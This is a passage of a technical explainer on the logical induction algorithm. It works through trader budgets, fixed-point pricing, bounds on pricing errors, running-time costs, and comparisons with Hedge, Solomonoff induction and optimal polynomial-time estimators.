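Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a share of one unproved statement, and the next day wants to pay 60 cents for a share of another. In the worst case both statements are false and the trader loses $1.20. The copy with a $1 budget has only 40 cents left for the second purchase, so it buys two thirds of a share. It never trades again, because the original trader's possible loss now exceeds $1. The copy with a $2 budget buys both shares in full and keeps trading.

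*MarketMaker* receives the firm's combined order, which is a continuous function of the day's prices. To see why suitable prices exist, suppose a rule raises each statement's price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, but keeps every price between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the only trades the firm can order are buying statements that cost exactly $1 and selling statements that cost exactly $0, and neither can make money in any world.

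For example, suppose the firm trades only φ, and at a price of x dollars it orders 1 − 2x² shares. It buys at low prices, sells at high ones, and orders nothing when x is the square root of 1/2, or about 70.7 cents. But LIA's prices have to be fractions, and the square root of 1/2 isn't one. MarketMaker therefore accepts a nearby fraction, as long as the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. It finds one by going through all possible lists of prices until one passes this test, which is very slow. The firm can gain up to 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on, so its total gain stays below $1 however long LIA runs.

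MarketMaker's test covers every world, including those in which 1+1 is not 2, so it does not use proofs. Proofs affect the prices only because some traders buy the statements that the deductive process has released, and because Budgeter leaves out worlds that those statements rule out.

### The ceiling on each trader's winnings

The firm as a whole gains less than $1, so one trader can gain much more only if the others lose enough to cover it. After weighting, the copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars. The first trader's copies can lose at most 25 cents, 25 cents, 18.75 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which adds up to $1. The second trader's copies can lose at most 50 cents in all, the third's 25 cents, and so on, so all the traders together can lose at most $2.

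Now suppose the copy of trader k with budget b has gained G dollars. Its contribution to the firm is 2^(−k−b) × G. Everyone else has lost at most $2, and the firm has gained less than $1, so this contribution is less than $3. In other words,

G < 3·2^(k+b).

The inequality holds every day, in every world possible on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same $2 limit on losses to prove that LIA is a logical inductor. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit, and so would the firm, but MarketMaker prevents that. The proof requires only that a ceiling exists, but we also need its size to count errors.

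### Errors after the proof is out

Suppose a trader searches the released statements for φ and, from the day it finds φ, buys one share every day, whatever the price. Since φ is true in every world that is still possible, the trader can't lose, and Budgeter doesn't change the trades of the copy with a $1 budget. The trader gains 1 − P_n(φ) dollars on day n, which is at least ε whenever the price is 1 − ε or less. After the trader joins, the price is therefore 1 − ε or less on fewer than 3·2^(k+b)/ε days, with b = 1.

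If the trader is in place 100 and ε is one cent, this comes to about 7.6 × 10^32 days.

Assuming place 100 is also optimistic. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, about 2^100 programs come before the first one with 100 bits. A trader that takes 100 bits to describe may therefore be near place 2^100. The limit on errors then has about 3.8 × 10^29 digits, and the trader doesn't join until about day 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues don't prescribe an order for the list, so LIA has no single error count of this kind.

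These figures are upper limits, not estimates. They tell us how many errors it would take to make one particular trader too rich, and another trader may correct the price long before that. In this case it's easy to find one that does. Let a trader wait for the proof of φ as before, but then buy 2^n shares on day n instead of one. The number 2^n takes only n + 1 binary digits to write, so the trader still runs in polynomial time. It can't lose either, and its gain on day n alone, 2^n × (1 − P_n(φ)), has to stay under the ceiling. So once this trader has joined and found the proof,

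1 − P_n(φ) < 3·2^(k+1−n).

Ten days after the trader joins, the right-hand side is about 0.6 cents, and it halves every day after that. With the trader in place 100, a proved statement always costs more than 99 cents after day 109, if the trader has found the proof. The table compares the two traders.

| Shares bought on day n | Place in the list | Limit on days at 99 cents or less |
|---|---|---|
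| 1 | 100 | about 7.6 × 10^32 |
| 2^n | 100 | 109 |
| 1 | 2^100 | a number with about 3.8 × 10^29 digits |
| 2^n | 2^100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The enormous count in the first row therefore reflects the small bets made by the trader in the derivation more than any weakness of LIA. A single trader that bets more can even buy 2^n shares of every theorem it has found so far, so there is one date after which every theorem it has found costs more than 99 cents.

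The date applies only to statements whose proof the trader has already found. Nobody can compute in general when the trader will find a proof, so the date is consistent with the result that no program can compute waiting times.

### Errors before the proof

The errors that matter to a user come earlier, while the statement is still open. An argument much like the one against waiting rules shows that even the number of these errors has no computable limit.

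No program can compute, for every statement φ, a number B(φ) such that if φ is provable, its price is 75 cents or less on at most B(φ) days. If one could, we could follow the prices of φ and ¬φ, and one of them would eventually have more such days than its bound. That statement isn't provable, so we could separate provable statements from refutable ones, which no algorithm can do.

No general rule bounds the total number of errors that LIA, or any other logical inductor, makes on a provable statement. Only the errors made on days after the proof appears can be bounded.

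LIA does limit the number of large price swings, even for open statements. The trader from the convergence proof makes at least 10 cents every time the price goes from below 40 cents to above 60. It risks less than a dollar, so its copy with a $1 budget trades without interference. After this trader joins, there are fewer than 3·2^(k+1)/0.1 such swings, or about 7.6 × 10^31 if k is 100. This bound holds whether φ is provable, refutable or independent, and nobody has to know which. Once the list of traders is fixed, a program can find the right trader's place in it for any φ, and so compute the bound before LIA posts any prices.

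No program can do the same for the date of the last swing. Suppose one could. For any statement and any band of prices, it would return a day after which the price never again crosses the whole band in either direction. Take the band from 20 to 30 cents, and watch the price of φ after the day the program returns:

- If the price is ever below 20 cents, it can never again rise above 30, so φ isn't provable.
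- If the price is ever above 30 cents, it can never again fall below 20, so φ isn't refutable.

The search runs forever only if the price stays inside the band. If we run a second search at the same time on the band from 70 to 80 cents, with its own date, the price can't stay inside both bands, so one of the searches must end. Again we could separate provable statements from refutable ones. A user of LIA can therefore know how many swings are possible, but has no general way to know whether the last one is over.

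Few swings don't imply few errors, either. Suppose the price of a provable statement rises slowly from 10 cents to a dollar over a trillion days. It crosses the band from 40 to 60 cents only once, but the price is in error on almost every one of those days.

### Adding a trader by hand

A trader far down LIA's list has a tiny weight, so the upper bound it gives on LIA's errors is very high. Someone who cares about one statement can lower that bound by adding a trader to the firm by hand with a larger weight.

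If this trader has a weight of 1 and buys one share of φ a day once the deductive process has released φ, the firm still gains less than $1 in total. The traders on the list lose at most $2, so the new trader gains less than $3. After the release, φ therefore costs 1 − ε or less on fewer than 3/ε days. For a tolerance of one cent, that is fewer than 300 days, compared with 7.6 × 10^32 for the same strategy at position 100 on the list. The new trader never loses money, so the other ceilings don't change, and the modified algorithm is still a logical inductor.

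The added trader can be any computable strategy, fast or slow, so the designer doesn't have to pick a single statement. The trader could buy one share of every statement in D_n on every day n. It still couldn't lose, and its total gain would still be under $3. Across all theorems and all days, a released theorem would be priced at 99 cents or less fewer than 300 times. If the trader instead bought 2^n shares of each released theorem on day n, this would never happen after day 8.

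The person who writes the program thus largely determines how many errors LIA can make on proved statements, and the difficulty of the statements has little effect. The improvement requires no mathematical insight from the inductor, because the added trader only looks up which theorems have been released and pushes their prices toward 1.

### Choosing where an independent statement settles

An added trader can determine even the final price of an independent statement. *Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence*, a forum post listed in MIRI's November newsletter (MIRI, 2016), proves this.

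For any fraction a strictly between 0 and 1, we can add a trader that steers the price of φ toward a. The trader has a weight of 1 and no budget limit. If the price P_n(φ) is below a, it buys a − P_n(φ) shares, and if the price is above a, it sells P_n(φ) − a shares. For example, if a is 0.7, the trader buys a fifth of a share at 50 cents, sells a fifth at 90 cents, and does nothing at 70 cents.

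At 50 cents, the trade gains 10 cents in worlds where φ is true and loses 10 cents in worlds where it is false. Now average the two outcomes, giving the first a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3. The result is a gain of 4 cents, or 0.04 dollars, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the price and a. This is no coincidence. For any price P, the average is

a·(a − P)(1 − P) + (1 − a)·(a − P)(0 − P) = (a − P)².

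Measured this way, the trader never loses money, and it gains whenever the price differs from a.

MarketMaker sets a limit to this gain. The firm gains less than $1 and the listed traders lose at most $2, so the steering trader gains less than $3 in every possible world. Because φ is independent, worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false both remain possible every day. The weighted average of the trader's gains in the two kinds of world is therefore also below $3. But that average is the sum of the squared gaps, so over all days

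Σ (P_n(φ) − a)² < 3.

The squared gaps between the price and a add up to less than 3, so the gaps must shrink to zero and the price settles on a. The forum proof establishes this limit by a similar argument. Each day the price is off by 10 cents or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so there are fewer than 300 such days. By the same reasoning, the price is off by a cent or more on fewer than 30,000 days. With a weight of 300 instead of 1, the sum would stay below 0.01, so the price would never be off by 10 cents or more.

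The steered market is still a logical inductor because the steering trader's losses are bounded. Its average gain is never negative, and it gains less than $3 whether φ is true or false. For a = 0.7, it therefore loses less than $7 where φ is false and less than $1.29 where φ is true. These losses can raise the other traders' ceilings by a fixed factor, but the ceilings remain finite.

This finally limits the total number of errors on a single statement, counting from day 1, but the designer has to know beforehand that φ is independent. That is known for "PA is consistent", but not for an open conjecture.

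If the designer is wrong and φ is provable, the argument still applies until the released theorems settle φ, because worlds where φ is true and worlds where it is false both remain possible. The price therefore stays within 10 cents of 70 cents on all but 300 days, however long the proof takes to appear. If it takes a trillion days, the price is off by 20 cents or more on nearly all of them, so the steering trader has made the price predictable but not more accurate. Once the proof is out, traders that buy ever larger amounts of φ outweigh the steering trader, which never orders more than one share, and the price goes to $1.

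Even when φ really is independent, its final price depends on the designer's choice, not on whether φ is true. A designer can steer the price of "PA is consistent" to 99 cents or to one cent, and the limit of 300 days is the same in both cases.

The forum proof covers any finite list of statements at once. For two statements there are four combinations of truth values, and the designer chooses a probability for each, much as before. The proof uses a variant that *Universal Inductors* describes, in which the prices form a probability distribution every day, not only in the limit. A universal inductor starts without any theorems, and one adds a theory by conditioning on its axioms. The designer can't choose this freely for all statements together, because there are far more ways to spread probability over the completions of a theory than there are programs to compute an inductor.

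### Money tied up in unproved statements

Upper bounds on the number of errors are less informative for sequences of theorems, where the inductor is supposed to assign high probability to each theorem before it is proved. A trader that buys an unproved theorem isn't paid until the proof arrives, and until then the market loses nothing from its errors.

The trader in the proof of provability induction holds at most one unproved share at a time. Suppose the deductive process releases the nth theorem of some sequence on day 2^n, and the market keeps pricing the nth theorem at 90 cents on day n. The trader's first five purchases then go as follows:

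| Purchase | Theorem, and day of purchase | Day of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 16 |
| Fourth | 16 | 65,536 |
| Fifth | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |

The last entry has 19,729 digits, and by that day the trader has made 50 cents. Between the trader's fifth purchase and that day, the market can misprice every theorem in the sequence without losing more money to this trader, because the trader already holds its one share.

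At 10 cents a purchase, a trader in place 100 could make nearly 7.6 × 10^31 purchases before reaching its ceiling. The proof for its mth purchase arrives on a day numbered by a tower of m twos, such as 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536 for m = 4. With only this trader to correct it, the market could go on mispricing the sequence until a day numbered by a tower of about 7.6 × 10^31 twos.

Spreading the money over many theorems doesn't help much. On day 65,536, the deductive process has released only the first 16 theorems. Everything the trader has spent on theorems 17 to 65,536 is still tied up, so the total can't exceed the amount it can afford to lose. A trader that waits for proofs can invest its money only about once per line of the table, however it divides the money.

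Reinvesting the profits helps much more. This supports the remark by Garrabrant and colleagues that a cleverer trader would be faster. If the trader starts with stakes of just under a dollar and puts nearly all its money into each new purchase at 90 cents a share, every proof multiplies its money by about 10/9. It then reaches the ceiling of 3·2^101 dollars after about 675 purchases, instead of 7.6 × 10^31. The day this happens is still a tower of about 675 twos.

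A trader can also avoid the wait by selling early, as in preemptive learning, if the price of a theorem rises before its proof appears. LIA's list contains traders of all these kinds, and any one of them may force the market to learn the pattern sooner. So these dates, too, are only upper limits that come from particular strategies.

Much of the delay comes from how slowly the proofs arrive. If the nth theorem came out on day 2n instead of day 2^n, each purchase would tie up the money only until the date had doubled. The reinvesting trader would then complete its 675th purchase on day 2^675, or about day 10^203. That is far sooner than a tower of 675 twos, but still much too long to wait.

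## What the algorithm costs to run

A day in LIA lasts as long as it takes to find that day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal", and a single day could outlast the universe with as few as 20 statements to price. Even a small bound on the number of days with errors, such as 109, may therefore be far more days than any computer could run.

### Prices that depend on themselves

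Traders' orders depend on the day's prices, but LIA sets those prices based on the orders. If most traders want to buy φ at 60 cents, the price is too low. Raising it to 70 cents may turn some buyers into sellers and change other traders' orders for a different statement ψ. Each trader therefore gives LIA a formula for its order at every possible price, and LIA searches for prices close to a *fixed point*, a set of prices that stays the same when adjusted in response to the orders.

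The circularity is especially strong when a statement is about its own price, such as "my price on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, given one such statement for each day, the price of day n's statement on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how confident you are that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. The price has to end up so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing whether it will be above or below.

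With only one statement, a graph shows why a fixed point exists. The horizontal axis is the old price and the vertical axis is the adjusted price. Both prices lie between $0 and $1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the adjusted price equals the old one. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any finite number of prices at once, but it doesn't give its location.

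### Trying one candidate after another

LIA finds its prices by trial and error. Suppose the whole firm is the trader from the last section, which orders 1 − 2x² shares of φ at a price of x dollars. The fixed point is about 70.7 cents. LIA might try fractions in order of their denominators (0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on) and accept the first one at which the firm can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n. At 1/2, the trader buys half a share and gains 25 cents if φ is true. That is within the limit on days 1 and 2, but not on day 3, when the limit is 12.5 cents.

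| Day | Largest gain allowed | First fraction accepted | Fractions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 1/2 | 3 |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | 2/3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.1 cents | 5/7 | 18 |
| 7 | 0.78 cents | 7/10 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.39 cents | 12/17 | 93 |

With more statements, a candidate is a list of prices, one for each statement. If the firm trades 20 statements and LIA prices each in steps of one cent, there are 101 possible prices for each statement and 101^20, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible lists. LIA checks each list against all 2^20, or about a million, ways of marking the statements true or false. Going through all the lists would take about 1.3 × 10^46 checks.

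Most of these checks are unnecessary. The test covers every assignment, including contradictory ones, so the firm's best case is always the one in which everything it buys is true and everything it sells is false, and it is enough to calculate the gain in that case. But this still leaves 1.2 × 10^40 lists, and a computer that tested 10^18 of them per second would need about 390 trillion years to test them all. LIA stops at the first list that passes, so it might finish early, but nothing in the construction makes that likely.

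The required precision also doubles every day. Suppose one-cent steps are barely fine enough on day 7. On day 8 the firm may gain only half as much, so in general the steps have to be half as large. With 20 statements, halving the steps multiplies the number of lists by about a million. By day 17 there are about 10^100 lists, even if no new trader has added a statement.

Budgeter, the subroutine that limits each trader's losses, adds more computation. It can't use the shortcut because it considers only the worlds that are still possible given the released theorems. Checking whether a given marking of the 20 statements is possible means solving a satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for those. The formula for a trader's reduced order then contains a term for each possible marking, up to about a million, and LIA has to re-evaluate the formula for every list of prices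 it tries.

### How hard it is to find a fixed point

For a single statement, bisection is much faster than trying fractions. The trader in the table buys when φ is free and sells when φ costs a dollar, so a fixed point lies in between. Bisection tests the price in the middle, keeps the half in which buying turns into selling, and repeats. On day 100 this takes about 100 steps, whereas going through LIA's list of fractions would take at least 10^29.

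Halving doesn't work for two or more statements, because changing one price can alter the orders for all the others. In 1989, Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that any method that can only evaluate a function may need exponentially many evaluations to find an approximate fixed point. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng later determined how fast the number of evaluations grows when the number of dimensions is fixed. For 20 prices, halving the step means the best possible method needs about 2^19 times as many evaluations in the worst case. LIA's crude search, which tries every list, needs 2^20 times as many, so by this measure it is not much worse.

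LIA can read the traders' formulas as well as evaluate them. Papadimitriou introduced a class of problems called PPAD in 1994 to describe this situation. In a PPAD problem, a solution always exists because it lies at the end of a path through an enormous network, but the path may be exponentially long. Two of the hardest problems in this class are finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point of a function given by a formula and finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. A fast algorithm for either would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but a proof that it doesn't would also prove P ≠ NP.

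The hard cases can arise in LIA. Let F be any continuous function that turns a list of prices into another list of prices, and consider a trader that orders F(x) − x shares at prices x. If F(x) is higher than x for some statement, the trader buys shares in it for less than a dollar each and gains if the statement is true. If F(x) is lower, the trader sells shares for more than nothing and gains if the statement is false. The only prices at which this trader can't gain are the fixed points of F, so a fast general method for setting LIA's prices would also find Brouwer fixed points quickly. Prices may still be easy to find for a particular collection of traders, as they are for the one in the table.

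### Why LIA has no definite running time

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the rational numbers.

Suppose one of the traders may run for n^100 steps on day n. If it is second on the list, LIA has to allow it 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, on day 2. If it is millionth, LIA doesn't run it until day 1,000,000. The order also determines which statements need prices, since LIA prices only those that its current traders might trade. On day 10, one list might require three prices and another three million. The order of the list of rational numbers can matter too. A list that began with a trillion fractions near zero would delay the search whenever the right price was 70 cents.

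Moving a trader up the list makes each day require more computation, but it also lowers the limit on how much that trader can win, so LIA may need fewer days to correct the errors the trader exploits. Someone interested only in Goldbach's conjecture would want to put the relevant traders first. LIA cannot choose them itself, and its computing time goes to whatever its traders happen to trade.

### Fewer days or cheaper days

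Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the trade-off between computing per day and the number of days needed, but part of it depends only on how a day is defined. For any logical inductor, one can build a second market whose prices on day n are the first market's prices on day 2^n. If the first market's price for φ settles on day 1,048,576, the second market's price settles on day 20, after the same amount of computing.

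The second market is also a logical inductor, for a deductive process that releases by day n everything the original one released by day 2^n. If a trader could exploit it, the same trader could exploit the first market by trading only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it would have more time for its calculations. A settling time in days therefore means little unless one also knows how much computing each day takes.

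Admitting only faster traders greatly reduces the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would work just as well with linear-time traders, whose running time grows in proportion to n, but the market would lose some of the properties they prove. A trader can't order a statement that it has no time to write down. If a statement takes 20 symbols and a trader writes one symbol per step, a trader with n steps can order at most 50 statements on day 1,000, while a trader with n² steps can order 50,000. If prices are set in steps of one cent, there are about 10^100 possible lists of prices for 50 statements and about 10^100,000 for 50,000.

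The proofs in the 2016 paper suggest which properties a market might lose if it admitted only faster traders. The traders that make the limiting prices add up correctly can write out their order for day n in time proportional to the logarithm of n. The trader that keeps the price of an independent statement away from zero is slower, with a running time of about n³ log n as written. In a market that admitted only linear-time traders, such a price might therefore fall to zero, unless a faster trader could also prevent this.

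### Ahead of the proof in days

A logical inductor's lead over the deductive process is measured in days, and the inductor may do far more computation on those days than finding the proof would take.

In the earlier example, LIA was almost 10^50 days ahead of the proof about prg(50). Suppose that prg takes 10^n steps on input n, and that on day n LIA has to price n statements in steps of 2^(−n). LIA then has about 2^(n²) possible lists of prices to choose from, which on day 50 is about 10^752. Running prg on 50 would take 10^50 steps. A computer fast enough to try all those lists could run prg and produce the proof long before LIA had finished setting its price.

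For slower programs, the inductor does save computing time. If prg takes Ack(n,n) steps, the run is longer than 2^(n²) steps from n = 4 on, and by n = 50 the search through 10^752 lists is trivial by comparison. Provability induction holds for every such program, however slow, so for any given inductor there are programs whose outputs take longer to compute than to predict. The abstract of the 2016 paper says that LIA learns patterns "often long before having the resources to evaluate the statements". This is true of programs that take longer than LIA, once LIA has learned the pattern, but not of programs like the one that takes 10^n steps.

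The distinction matters for the use that *Math for AI safety* suggests, in which an agent with limited computing power updates its confidence that an opponent will cooperate while it looks for a proof. An agent limited to 10^20 steps could use them all to look for the proof, but it couldn't complete LIA's search through 10^40 lists of prices, so it would need an approximation that takes less computation.

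### Implementations and variants

*Logical induction in Python* is a software package that implements LIA for small examples and, according to its documentation, puts simplicity before efficiency. The user supplies one trader with each new observation, so the program doesn't have to work through a list of all possible traders. The documentation includes a sample run with two updates, which is far too few to measure convergence. After the first update, "the sky is blue" is priced at $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at $0. These prices are incoherent, since the first statement implies the second, but the criterion allows incoherent prices on any finite number of days. After the second update there are three statements, and the prices of the original two are reversed.

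Other designs change the rules of the market but still require finding a fixed point. *Market Logic I* describes an earlier draft of logical induction in which traders could exchange a fifth of a share in a statement plus a fifth of a share in its negation for 20 cents. If the shares were priced at 50 and 45 cents, the pair would cost 19 cents, so traders would keep buying until the two prices added up to a dollar. Rules like this might reduce the number of worlds the algorithm has to consider, but it would still have to find the prices. *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* outlines a related inductor that uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's to rules that may allow several answers at once. It also relies on finding prices near a fixed point at which one can verify that traders will earn very little.

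As a more practical approach for a limited domain, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a collection of constant-time and linear-time traders and using a standard approximation method, such as gradient descent, to find nearly stable prices. Gradient descent changes the prices in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the traders' possible gain. It can get stuck at prices where that gain is still too large, and if this happened often enough, a trader might exploit the market. One could at least detect the problem, because the largest possible gain at given prices is easy to calculate once the orders are known. As of 2016, no one had tested whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

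A search of research papers, websites and news up to December 2026 found no other implementation of LIA, no machine-checked version of its construction, and no measurement of how many days or how much computing a logical inductor takes to converge.

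## Finite-time guarantees in other theories of prediction

A logical inductor's price for a statement eventually converges, but the theory doesn't specify when. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also doesn't provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. Several other theories of prediction provide numerical bounds, but these cover totals or averages over many predictions, so they don't guarantee a good probability for one particular statement by a specified time.

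### Prediction with expert advice

Suppose a forecaster has to give a probability of rain every day and can consult 1,000 experts, without knowing which are any good. Each day the experts announce their probabilities, the forecaster announces its own, and the weather then determines everyone's loss. If the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't. The forecaster's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the expert who turns out to be best.

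The standard method, called Hedge, forecasts a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. All experts start with a weight of 1. After each round, Hedge multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate, so experts who do badly soon count for little. With N experts, T rounds and the best choice of η,

regret ≤ √(T·ln N / 2).

*MetaCURL* (2024) gives this as a known result for any convex loss between 0 and 1. The proof tracks the total weight of the experts, which starts at N. If the best expert's total loss is L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), so the final total weight is at least that much. Each round in which the forecaster loses ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), so if the forecaster's total loss over T rounds is L, the final total weight is at most N·e^(−ηL + Tη²/8). Combining the two bounds gives L − L* ≤ ln N/η + Tη/8, and η =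 √(8·ln N/T) minimizes the right-hand side.

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a round, even if an adversary chooses the weather. A forecaster who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can let η fall over time. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), the regret is then at most √(T·ln N), which is 263 here, and no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth. To see why, suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains. Any forecaster then loses about 5,000 over 10,000 days, while the luckiest of 1,000 experts who guess at random typically loses only about 4,840, so every forecaster has a regret of about 160.

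Adding experts requires few extra rounds. If the experts are all 2^100 programs of 100 bits, about 350,000 rounds are enough to bring the regret below 0.01 per round. But the forecaster would have to run all 2^100 programs in every round.

The bound doesn't guarantee accuracy in any particular round. A forecaster that matched the best expert for 9,815 rounds and was then completely wrong in the last 185, while the expert was right, would still satisfy it. The bound is also relative to the best expert, so if all 1,000 experts are bad, the forecaster may be bad too.

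Hedge can't improve its forecast of a single statement while that statement is open. If the forecaster assigns a probability to Goldbach's conjecture every day, it can't calculate any expert's loss until somebody settles the conjecture, so every expert keeps its starting weight until the forecast is no longer needed.

### Answers that arrive late

Late answers also explain most of the enormous dates derived for LIA. The trader that reinvests its profits multiplies its money with each proof, much as Hedge multiplies its weights, but spends nearly all its time waiting for proofs.

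Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied forecasters that predict the results of large computations from the results of smaller ones, with no limit on how late an answer may arrive. They showed that even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero.

This can happen with the groups of 1, 10, 100 and more statements from the discussion of calibration, where a whole group is true if one remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. Suppose the forecaster learns the answers for a group only after forecasting every statement in it. If nobody can predict the digits, the best forecast is always 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5 per statement. But whenever a digit is even, an expert who always says "true" has been right on at least 90% of all statements so far. The forecaster's average regret against that expert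 is then at least 0.4, and this will recur as long as even digits keep appearing.

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gives an algorithm that judges forecasters only on widely spaced predictions, chosen so that the results are independent. The algorithm converges on the best possible predictions, but the paper gives only "very weak bounds" on how long this takes.

### Solomonoff induction

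Hedge needs a list of experts. Ray Solomonoff's *Solomonoff induction* in effect uses every program as an expert. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by mixing the programs' predictions, giving more weight to shorter programs. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published a bound on the method's errors 14 years after the method itself.

Suppose a computable random process μ generates the bits, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. On each round, the error is the difference between the probability that Solomonoff's predictor M gives to the next bit being 0 and the true probability under μ. The expected sum of the squared errors, over all rounds forever, is at most

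(ln 2 / 2)·K(μ),

plus a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, write the same bound with ln √2 in place of (ln 2)/2. For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is about 35. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,500, apart from the constant.

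The bound holds because the mixture M includes μ, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). M therefore gives any string of bits at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The natural logarithm of μ's probability divided by M's never exceeds K(μ)·ln 2, however long the string. Each round adds, on average, at least twice the squared error to this logarithm, so the squared errors add up, on average, to at most half of K(μ)·ln 2.

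This bounds the total error over the whole sequence, but not the settling time. For example, a short program can print a sequence of zeros with a single 1 at position Ack(10,10), so the total error is small. But after so many zeros, M assigns the 1 a probability close to 0, so its error there is nearly as large as possible. The 1 could also be at the largest position that any program of about 100 bits can print. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, these positions grow faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no computable function of K(μ) bounds the time of the last large error. For a deterministic sequence, the error at time t is below 1/t except on a vanishing fraction of time steps, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes, but these exceptions can come at any time.

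No program can compute M's predictions exactly, and no computable predictor could have a bound like this for every computable source. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always outputs the bit the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor has an error of at least 0.5 in every round.

Solomonoff induction also assumes away logical uncertainty. A short program prints the digits of π, so after a limited amount of error, M predicts the 10^100th digit as confidently as the thousandth. M would do no better than other methods at predicting provability itself. No program prints the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if PA proves the nth statement and 0 otherwise, so that sequence has no finite K(μ) and the bound doesn't apply.

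Often only some of the bits in a sequence are predictable. In 00 11 00 00 11 00…, for example, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others may follow no rule at all. Earlier work showed that M's errors on the predictable bits go to zero, but not how fast. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some computable patterns the sum of these errors can grow without bound, though very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the upper bound they prove for it roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the program for the pattern.

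Bauwens and Kuznetsov get a much better result for classification. Suppose a learner watches video files one after another and has to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a program that generates realistic films would be enormous, so Solomonoff's original bound, which covers predicting both the films and their labels, is useless here. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the total squared error on the labels alone grows roughly as the cube of the length of the rule's program, provided that the rule runs within some fixed computable time limit. The learner still has to see the correct label after each film, and it may be wrong about any particular film.

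### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, limits the predictor's computing time and asks for the best predictions possible within that limit. Kosoy's example is a bet with a friend about a passing car's license plate, 7614829. The friend says the number is composite and offers ten to one. There is no time to look for factors, but about 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 22%. At ten to one, anything above 9% makes the bet worth taking. (The number turns out to be 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses.)

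To define a good estimate, Kosoy takes a whole distribution of questions for each size k, such as all k-digit license plates. An estimator P is *optimal* if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any power of k. If even the best fast program can do no better than guess, the optimal estimate is 50%, and Kosoy shows that cryptographic functions provide such cases if they are as hard to invert as most researchers believe.

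The error is averaged over questions, so a single question hardly affects it. If all ten million seven-digit plates are equally likely, raising the estimate for 7614829 from 22% to 100% increases the average squared error by less than one ten-millionth. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so ε(k) may be large for seven-digit numbers and small only for much longer ones.

Kosoy's proofs that optimal estimators exist use a looser standard for ε, which allows for any improvement that a polynomial increase in computing resources could bring. By that standard, optimal estimators exist for every distribution of questions if the program may use a short *advice string*, supplied from outside, for each size. Kosoy also proves that they exist without advice when one can efficiently generate random questions along with answers that are right on average. The estimator then tries every short program on a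 large sample of these questions and uses the one that does best. It is again learning from feedback, but it produces the feedback itself.

The method fails if there is only one question of each size. A single bit of advice can store the answer, so the best competing estimator makes no errors, and an optimal estimator would have to be nearly perfect. Settling times have the same problem, because for any one statement some program prints the right number. An estimate can be called as good as possible for its computing time only when the same program has to answer many questions.

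Kosoy therefore doubts that sentences of formal logic in general have meaningful probabilities. A bet on a license plate has a known deadline, because testing the number takes a known amount of time. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on whether odd perfect numbers exist, and there is no direct way to check the continuum hypothesis.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies some of the ideas of logical induction to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. One option might give a reward equal to the next in a series of remote binary digits of π, and another might give 0.6 for certain. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent should learn to take the 0.6.

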